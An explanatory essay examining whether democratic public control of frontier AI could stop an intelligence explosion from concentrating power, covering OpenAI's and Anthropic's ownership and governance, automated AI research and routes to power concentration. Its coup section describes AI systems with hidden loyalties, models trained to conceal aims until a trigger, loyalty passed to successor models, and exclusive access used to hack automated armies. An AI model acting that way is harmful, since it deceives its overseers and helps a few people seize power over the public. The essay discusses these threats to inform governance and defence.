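# Whether democratic public control of AI could prevent an intelligence explosion from concentrating power in a few owners

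## What the question means and who owns advanced AI today

Democratic public control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that bodies which citizens can learn about, contest and replace should decide what the most capable AI systems are for, who may use them and what they may do. At present, private companies make most of those decisions. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) describes how boards, managers and engineers choose what to build, the revenue goes back to the companies, and citizens can only react to the results or try to limit them by law. Most industries run this way. AI may be a special case because AI systems have begun to do the work of improving AI, and progress could become much faster than the changes elections, courts and legislatures usually deal with. Whoever controlled the leading systems during such a period might gain power that nobody else could check.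 Supporters of public control hope it would prevent this.

### How a frontier AI system is made

Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, including unreleased ones that their makers use internally. A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds these systems. It trains them using compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. During training, a program feeds the system enormous quantities of text, images and code, and the system predicts what comes next. After each prediction, the program adjusts billions of numbers inside the system to make its predictions slightly more accurate. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the developer sets tasks such as fixing a software bug, and the training program adjusts the same numbers to make success more likely.

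The numbers left at the end of training are the model's weights. They are stored in a very large file that is extremely expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run many copies of the system at once. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The makers of the most prominent models mostly keep theirs secret and sell access, which they can withdraw.

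The cost of training explains why so few organisations build the most advanced AI. Furendal cites estimates of about $900 for training the Transformer, the 2017 Google design from which today's language models descend, and around $190 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Another estimate for Gemini Ultra, which includes chips and salaries, is $630 million. Companies keep the details secret, and Furendal warns that most such figures rest on several layers of educated guesswork. Universities built most of the notable models until the mid-2010s. In 2023, companies released 108 models and academia released 28.

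Spending has grown a great deal since. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) estimates that large American technology companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. It gives a projection of close to $600 billion for AI investment in the United States in 2026.

### What an intelligence explosion is

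In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people could, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. The term now covers any period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, so that each advance speeds up the next.

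The term "intelligence explosion" often appears alongside a stricter one, "recursive self-improvement", which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. An intelligence explosion could start well before that point, with people still choosing the goals and judging the results while AI did everything in between, faster with each generation.

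Simple arithmetic shows why an intelligence explosion alarms people and why it might not happen. If one generation of AI takes a year to build, and each generation halves the time the next one needs, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and all later generations arrive within two years of the start. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the one before, the added difficulty cancels the added speed, and a new generation still arrives once a year.

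Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Experiments need chips, and chips need factories and electricity, which AI research cannot quickly supply. Anthropic lists both as possible constraints and acknowledges that today's steep trends may flatten, though it thinks a stall is unlikely. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* acknowledges that an intelligence explosion might end quickly and let slower projects catch up. The more worrying case is that the first project to automate AI research pulls far ahead of everyone else.

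### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had set itself the goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. In that month OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had got there, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research staff were already running 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, running programs and checking the results as it goes.)

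A second post, OpenAI's *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November and measured how often agents succeed. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not isolate a gain in ability. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI believes humans are still central to AI development.

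OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its people.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published similar evidence. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In an experiment published in April, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not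 carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

The main task still left to humans is choosing what to work on. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output. There are early signs that this is changing. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, showed its models only the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model or the human proposed the better next step. The company's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best of April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human had gone astray, the scores do not show that Claude has better judgment in general, but that selection does not as easily explain the rise over five months.

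METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems for such abilities, came to a compatible conclusion in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, which makes it harder for people outside the companies to tell whether an intelligence explosion has begun. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. Even so, AI now does a large part of the work of AI research, though humans still make most of the decisions about its direction.

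### Who owns the leading developers in December 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since October 2025 its commercial arm has been a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft then held about 27% of the shares, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation 26%, and current and former employees, together with outside investors, 47%. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. The Foundation controls the business despite holding a minority of the shares, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. It does so by appointing the company's directors, whom it can replace at any time, according to the copy of OpenAI's structure page on Longterm Wiki.

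Those percentages have since changed. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-investment valuation of $730 billion. Amazon committed $50 billion, and the chip designer NVIDIA and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each. If all of the new investment bought new shares at that price, it acquired about 13% of the company and every earlier holding shrank in proportion. Microsoft and the Foundation would each have been left with roughly 23%. The Foundation also holds rights to further shares, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) valued at $26.8 billion of that $167 billion total at the end of 2025.

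OpenAI remains a private company. The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* noted that its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, covered a new round of private funding in early November. On 2 December, Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had extended the round, still at $1.25 trillion. Because OpenAI is still raising money at that valuation, the figure deserves less weight than a market price.

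Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, is now a listed company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, reported that it had applied to list its ordinary shares on the Nasdaq exchange, and trading began in November. Two business partners, Amazon and Google, hold the largest outside stakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives their projected holdings after the offering, in shares that generally carry no vote. Members of the public who bought ordinary shares can vote, but they have little control because, under the structure described in the filing, a trust elects most of the board and a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else.

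Google, which makes the Gemini models, is part of Alphabet. Alphabet and Meta are both listed companies, so anyone can buy their shares, and a great many people own a small stake without having chosen to, through pensions and index funds. The Congressional Research Service includes both in a group of large technology companies that make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms. This wide ownership has not spread control as widely. At Meta, as Furendal points out, the founder Mark Zuckerberg is controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and merged it into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026.

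The main Chinese developers are also companies, not government laboratories. Alibaba, the publicly traded e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models, and DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Both have published the weights of many of their models. The Chinese state is still much closer to its AI industry than the US government is to its own. It has invested in AI firms for more than a decade, partly through government-backed venture funds, and the Congressional Research Service notes that these investments often give the state a say in certain decisions. In the United States, President Trump reportedly discussed with the industry the idea of government stakes in AI firms, but no details were public as of July 2026.

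These companies are financially linked. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns about a seventh of Anthropic while competing with it. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) interprets such stakes as a way for big technology firms to hedge their own AI work, and suspects that the firms stop short of control only because it would raise red flags.

### The four arrangements compared

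Under private ownership, founders, investors and other shareholders own the developers and the law limits what they may do, as is broadly the case in the United States now. Under state ownership for national advantage, a government owns developers to gain an economic or military lead over other countries, whether or not its citizens can hold it to account. Under democratic public ownership, the public owns the developers, or a large part of them, and exercises its rights through bodies that citizens can learn about, challenge and replace. Cooperative or trust ownership gives the shares, or the votes, to workers, to users, or to trustees with a duty to serve a stated purpose.

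Actual companies mix these forms of ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic have each placed a nonprofit or a trust above ordinary investors, and Chinese state funds own shares in private firms. We can therefore learn very little from a label such as "public" or "private" about who can overrule whom, which is what the comparison has to be based on. The question is which arrangement, if any, keeps those who control frontier AI answerable to everyone else while AI advances very fast.

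## How an intelligence explosion could put power in a few hands

Faster AI progress would give a few people power over others only through several steps. First, AI systems would have to do enough AI research to speed it up. The organisations where this happened would then have systems well ahead of everyone else's, and enough compute to run them in enormous numbers. Those systems would replace people in offices and laboratories, and later in government departments and armies. Whoever directed them could then carry out very large projects without persuading many people to help, and a strike or a refusal to obey orders would no longer stop them.

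Hadshar points out that large undertakings have until now needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. The leader of an organisation that size has to keep most of its people at least willing to cooperate.

Power is concentrated when a few people can impose their decisions on everyone else and nobody can remove or overrule them. Wealth and superior technology can lead to this but do not amount to it. An intelligence explosion could concentrate power in four main ways. One project's small lead in AI could grow until nobody can match it. Income could move from workers to the owners of capital. Rulers and firms could stop needing people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Or a small group could seize power outright. These routes overlap but rest on different assumptions, so an objection that rules out one may not rule out the others.

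### A small lead grows

As an illustration, suppose two projects follow the same path, but one starts six months after the other. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's systems are always twice as capable as the follower's. Now suppose that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the last, because better systems speed up the research. The first *n* doublings then take 30 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) months. The follower is still six months behind, but the leader now makes far more progress in six months.

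| Months since the leader started | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 times |
| 18 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 3.5 times |
| 24 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 8.6 times |
| 27 | 10.3 | 5.4 | 30 times |

This schedule could not last, because the formula fits infinitely many doublings into the first 30 months. Something would slow it down before then, though perhaps not before the lead had become very large. If each doubling instead took 20% longer than the last, the leader's advantage at month 24 would be only about 1.6 times.

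Which of these is more realistic depends on two opposing effects: better AI adds to the research workforce, while new discoveries become harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the balance with a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, stays steady at 1 and accelerates above 1. The paper cites Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. The estimates are substantially uncertain because they come from limited historical data and simplified models.

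The number of researchers AI could supply is another reason to take an intelligence explosion seriously. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI matched expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies now employ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the argument to research of every kind. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of AI cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once the two were similar in size, a century's worth of technological progress might take less than ten years. Whoever led in AI could then also gain a lead in weapons, manufacturing and much else.

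In the extreme case, the leading AI project could overpower everyone else. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, considers what might follow if one project built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the project might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly or disarm other powers, and so become a world government in practice. The explosion would have to be fast and long-lasting, and the project would have to depend little on outsiders. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to get this far, because its own government has far more hard power and can monitor it and take it over. A government project has no such superior at home, but other countries could still threaten war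 or withhold parts needed for chipmaking to get access to its systems.

### Income moves from workers to owners

Owners of AI might also gain power more slowly, through money. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, begins by explaining why fortunes have not kept growing faster and faster in the past. Capital, which here means everything productive apart from labour, has needed people to use it. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As owners accumulate more capital, each unit therefore earns less, and wages rise because workers are scarce. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%.

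Robots and AI systems that needed no workers would remove this brake. Owners could keep adding them without running out of people to operate them, and almost all income would eventually go to owners.

Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient to show how unequal that would be. It runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, which would probably gain more from automation than ordinary houses would. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could reach about 0.95 after full automation. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The gap could then keep widening, because the rich save more and have access to better investments. Private companies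 such as OpenAI, whose shares most people cannot buy, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

The weak point is the assumption that AI would make workers unnecessary. The "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. If it is above 1, capital's share of income grows as capital accumulates, and if it is below 1, that share shrinks. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, notes that most estimates are well below 1. Trammell and Patel agree, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, but argue that AI will change the figure. The existing estimates describe machines that needed operators, so they neither support this claim nor rule it out. Trammell and Patel also say that labour's share might rise if people remained essential for even some important goods.

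A rich owner also has to turn money into power. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier to justify "as long as democracy lasts", since a society that no longer depended on human effort would not have to reward it with high incomes. But redistribution would be difficult in practice because investors could move robot factories to whichever country taxed them least. Hadshar describes a more extreme possibility, in which one company or country outgrows the rest of the world for so long that it ends up with nearly all resources. She calls this speculative and lists several complications. Even with a much smaller share of resources, a company could have great influence over a government that relied on it for most of its revenue.

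### Rulers and firms stop needing people

Democracy might not last, for a related reason. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives even selfish rulers some reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could remove this reason. They define the intelligence curse as powerful actors losing their incentive to invest in people once general AI can do the work instead.

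Drago and Laine compare this "intelligence curse" to the problem of rentier states, which live mainly off oil or other resources rather than taxes on their citizens. Such states often neglect their people, because better schools would not bring in more revenue. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and other corporations came to play a role similar to oil's, it would be a sign that the curse was taking hold.

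Resource income alone does not determine how a state treats its people, however. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Oman spent heavily on public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, most people stayed extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers pay for welfare when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a state with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones. They put more hope in strong democratic institutions that exist before the money arrives, as Norway's did.

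*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence society by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions depend on their work. Police officers can refuse orders, and officials and judges use discretion in applying the law. If AI took over these jobs, elections might continue but have less and less effect on what the state did. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each company or ministry would adopt AI to save money and keep up with competitors. Companies that profited would use their money to influence policy and public opinion in favour of more automation. The paper also warns that redistributing AI wealth through the state would give the state more leverage over citizens.

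In this account, power could gradually shift to AI-run systems that no human effectively steers, rather than to a few people. A handful of owners might benefit for some time before they also lose control.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts show society sliding into disaster with hardly any opposition. They include feedback that worsens the process but omit feedback that could stop it, such as political movements and open conflict. This is a fair criticism, and such opposition makes a smooth, unnoticed decline less likely. But past movements often relied on people's ability to withhold their labour, which automation would weaken. Opposition would have its best chance early, while employers and governments still needed people.

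Trammell and Patel are more optimistic about the later period. They compare political power to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now maintain by going to the gym. Similarly, a society might deliberately keep power widely spread after work had stopped doing so. They would start with a high and progressive tax on capital, because they think only redistributing capital itself would keep both ownership and power widely spread.

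### A small group seizes power

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI systems instead of human supporters. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Coups hardly ever happen in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three ways very advanced AI could change this.

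One way power could become concentrated is through AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, without anyone clearly specifying what they should do if an order were illegal. During an international crisis, a government could deploy such systems in a hurry. AI used in a civil service or inside an AI company could also be made loyal to its leader.

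AI systems might also have hidden loyalties. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until a certain signal appears, but building a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without anybody noticing would be very difficult at present. Automated AI research would make it easier. If AI did all the development work, a chief executive could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to them, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Years later, an army might buy weapons run by these systems, and its inspectors might have much weaker AI than the company.

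The third danger is exclusive access. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they would probably never release the most dangerous abilities, such as weapons design, to the public. If AI also replaced a developer's own researchers, only a few senior people might be able to use the developer's best systems. They could use these systems to hack an automated army, or to build weapons without employees who might expose the plan. They might also get better political advice than all their opponents. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces did not intervene, so the plotters would not have to defeat the whole army.

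The report names heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to attempt such a coup, so taking AI away from company executives would leave much of the danger in place. Having several similarly capable companies would reduce the risk but not remove it. All of this assumes AI far more capable than today's, and the first two dangers also require armies and governments to hand important work over to it. According to the report, countermeasures such as audits for hidden loyalties could make the risk very low.

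### How the routes could combine

Hadshar's profile of the problem for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours includes a fictional scenario that combines several of these routes. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research and sets off an intelligence explosion. Its rivals, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government responds by merging all American AI development into Project Fortress, under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers.

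By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The president tries to stop Apex from merging with a competitor, but gives up when the council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would let China overtake the United States. Those models run on Apex technology, which subtly favours Apex. By 2035 the executives could take over openly, but they don't need to, because they control the systems that deliver nearly all the advice and news people receive.

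Hadshar stresses that the story is stylised and that events could go many other ways, so it isn't evidence of how likely the outcome is. But it shows how a government could gain formal authority over AI while depending on a company for the information it needed to use that authority.

### What could break the chain

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a million automated researchers might spend much of their time waiting for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research compute and cognitive labour. In its main model, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute. An alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on frontier systems, gives an elasticity close to zero, meaning that extra researchers achieve very little unless compute grows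 too. The data are too poor to settle which model is right. The more recent *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model, so it does not resolve the question.

Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on compute mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about very large systems, but researchers can already predict some results from small tests and may get better at it. A single training run can also take three months or more. These limits might prevent a runaway lead without spreading power more widely, since the companies with the most chips would still be ahead.

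Competition is another obstacle to concentrating power. The best models with published weights are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest public models. If progress is steady, that gap gives the leader only a modest advantage, but in the illustration above, a constant six-month gap becomes an enormous difference in capability. Comparisons between public models also understate the lead of the top developers, which have stronger systems they have not released. Developers that publish their weights today can also stop doing so.

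Falling prices also help spread AI. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, something that costs $100 today would cost about $28 in six months. Ordinary firms, universities and public bodies can soon afford abilities that were recently the best available, but not the newest ones. Efficiency gains also let the companies with the most compute run more copies of their own systems. Cheap AI therefore does more to prevent a monopoly on useful services than on the newest military or hacking abilities.

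Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan raise a different doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Hospitals, courts and ministries do not reorganise each time a new model comes out. This is a strong reason to expect incomes and state functions to change gradually. It is a weaker reason to expect gradual change inside an AI developer, where staff already delegate much of their work to agents, or in an army, if a leader wants to automate it quickly and has the authority to order it.

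### Which routes survive a slow explosion

If limited compute and cautious institutions slow progress enough for competitors to keep up, the runaway lead mostly disappears. A company with more chips or money might still stay ahead, but rivals and governments would have time to respond and systems nearly as good.

The shift of income to owners requires AI and robots that can replace workers almost completely, whether that takes five years or fifty. Trammell and Patel do not predict a date. If people remain necessary for important kinds of work, the shift will not happen, however fast AI research advances.

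Of the routes to concentrated power, the loss of people's bargaining power depends least on a sudden jump in AI capability or a single dominant actor. Drago and Laine expect AI to advance more gradually than the fastest scenarios suggest, with several powerful actors instead of one. Kulveit and colleagues assume no sudden jump in capability. Competition does not protect against this loss and may make it worse, because firms and states that keep people in their jobs could fall behind those that replace them with AI.

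A coup based on exclusive access or hidden loyalties would be harder if outsiders had comparable AI, because they would have a better chance of detecting it. A coup based on open loyalty would still be possible, since a president who controlled automated forces could use them against a parliament even if every other country had equally good AI. In a slow explosion, though, parliaments and courts would have years to decide whom those forces must obey, and the government would still need human soldiers for much of that time.

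## Owning AI, controlling it, and controlling it democratically

A government could buy a large share of a frontier AI developer and gain almost no say over what its systems do. In a large company, unlike a shop run by its owner, different people collect the profits, vote, choose the directors and run the business. Proposals for public ownership of AI tend to assume instead that whoever owns a developer decides what its systems do. Even a government that did gain a say might not answer to its own citizens.

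### Five rights that owners can hold separately

People own particular AI systems and the companies that build them, but, as Furendal notes, nobody can own AI in general, because it is a set of mathematical and statistical methods. Owning a system or a company combines several rights, five of which matter here.

Income rights entitle an owner to profits, dividends and gains in value. Voting rights let shareholders decide matters such as a merger. Shareholders usually elect the directors too, but a company can give the right to appoint directors to someone else, and that right matters more than most votes because directors hire and fire the chief executive. A fourth right is to hold the model weights. Somebody also directs the system's daily use by deciding which tasks it works on, who has access and what it refuses to do.

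Only the people who hold an AI's weights or manage its daily use control it directly. People with votes or board seats depend on others to carry out their instructions.

Most shareholders in big listed companies have income rights and little else. Someone with a tiny stake has no reason to study the company before voting, because their vote won't change the outcome. Furendal observes that ownership of these companies is already collective in a sense, because so many people share it, while managers and executives arguably hold the real control. A country that gave every citizen one share in an AI company would have the same problem on a larger scale.

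Some founders keep control by holding shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg's shares in Meta, for example, carry ten votes each. A founder who owned 14% of a company in such shares would have 62% of the votes if all other shares carried one vote. These arrangements are becoming more common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Large investors have objected for years, but they still want to own these companies.

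### OpenAI's nonprofit and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI tried to restrain its investors by putting a nonprofit in charge. Before 2025, the nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary that ran the business. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), and investors also pressured the board. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

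People still disagree about why the board dismissed Altman. Fortune mentions reports that safety concerns played a part, while *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites an independent review that blamed a breakdown in trust instead. The episode is therefore a poor test of whether a board could stop a dangerous project. It is better evidence of the limits of legal authority, because the directors had every legal right to dismiss Altman but could not uphold the decision once the staff were ready to work elsewhere.

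OpenAI's staff had leverage in the 2023 dispute over its chief executive because the company could not build AI without them. If AI systems did the research, a board could dismiss a chief executive without risking losing its whole workforce. But employees would also lose their best way to stop a board or an executive who was doing something dangerous. The outcome of a similar dispute might then depend on whose instructions the AI systems followed.

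The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded the terms in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit. The nonprofit holds a special class of stock that gives it power over the company's directors for as long as it keeps the stock. Only the nonprofit's board can appoint directors, though the memorandum does not describe its power to remove them as exclusive. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself, or, with an exception for acquisitions, to create new shares that can vote on directors. Delaware News (2025) reported that Delaware's attorney general had secured the same commitment on appointments.

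The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, OpenAI's original plan would at best have let directors balance the two. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may attend all the company's board meetings but may not be one of the company's directors.

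Those are strong terms, but they have gaps. The two boards share many members, and the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Under OpenAI's procedures, the chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to notice a problem and step in. A company could also go through much of an intelligence explosion using models it never released. The committee's broader right to approve actions on safety and security also covers development, but much would depend on how boldly it used that right.

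Voters have one small way to influence this structure, through California's elected attorney general. The attorney general must receive 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors, and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review such changes. But the memorandum the attorney general signed does not expressly grant a power to veto them, and people outside California cannot vote for that office.

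### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic chose a trust instead of a nonprofit parent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and trustees elect their successors. One of the original five, Paul Christiano, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026.

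The trust owns a single special share that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's stock market filing rules out any authority for the trustees over strategy or daily management. They influence Claude by giving advice and by electing most of the directors, who supervise the executives.

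Before the listing, the trust sometimes lacked a working majority on the board. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company's certificate of incorporation gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie.

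Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure and said that the required supermajorities would rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out how little the public knew about these terms. Loops did not find the mechanism in the certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

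The November 2026 listing then gave the founders a formal voting majority of their own. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion ordinary shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Ordinary shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote, however many exist, because a single share held by the founders' company carries the rest. Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

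The founders' share has no income rights, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but doing so would not reduce the control this share gives them. Lichtenberg describes two limits on that control. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share also disappears if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days.

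The trust and the founders together can now choose every director. The founders may prevail in a dispute with the trust, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they and the employees could together overrule it. (Employees hold another class of share, which votes only on limited matters.) Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Ordinary shareholders would still struggle to take over, because the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

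It is also unclear who would decide in an emergency. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

Both companies have weakened their investors' control, which could be valuable if investors wanted to rush out something unsafe. That control has gone to at most a few dozen directors, trustees and founders. Some of them may use it well, but the public cannot remove those who don't.

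### What makes control democratic

Control over AI is democratic to the extent that it meets four conditions, all of which an outsider could check.

Citizens must be able to learn what the people in charge are doing with AI. Some details, such as model weights and security plans, have to stay secret because publishing them would help thieves. Elected representatives or independent inspectors then need full access on the public's behalf. A company's report on itself is a weaker substitute. OpenAI has agreed to publish a yearly account of progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in September that the first was due soon.

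For control of AI to be democratic, opposition parties, journalists, courts and employees must be free to challenge a plan without punishment, and early enough to stop it.

Citizens or their representatives must also be able to replace the decision-makers on a date that the people in power cannot postpone.

Democratic control also requires the developer to obey. A parliament that voted to stop a training run would need a way to make the company stop and to check that it had. OpenAI's directors had formal authority in 2023, but within a week they had proved unable to enforce it.

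Meeting the four conditions does not require a referendum on every new model. Voters do not set interest rates, but in many countries they elect the politicians who appoint central bankers and can change the laws that govern central banks. Democratic control of a public body in charge of AI could be just as indirect and still meet all four conditions, provided each step between voters and that body worked.

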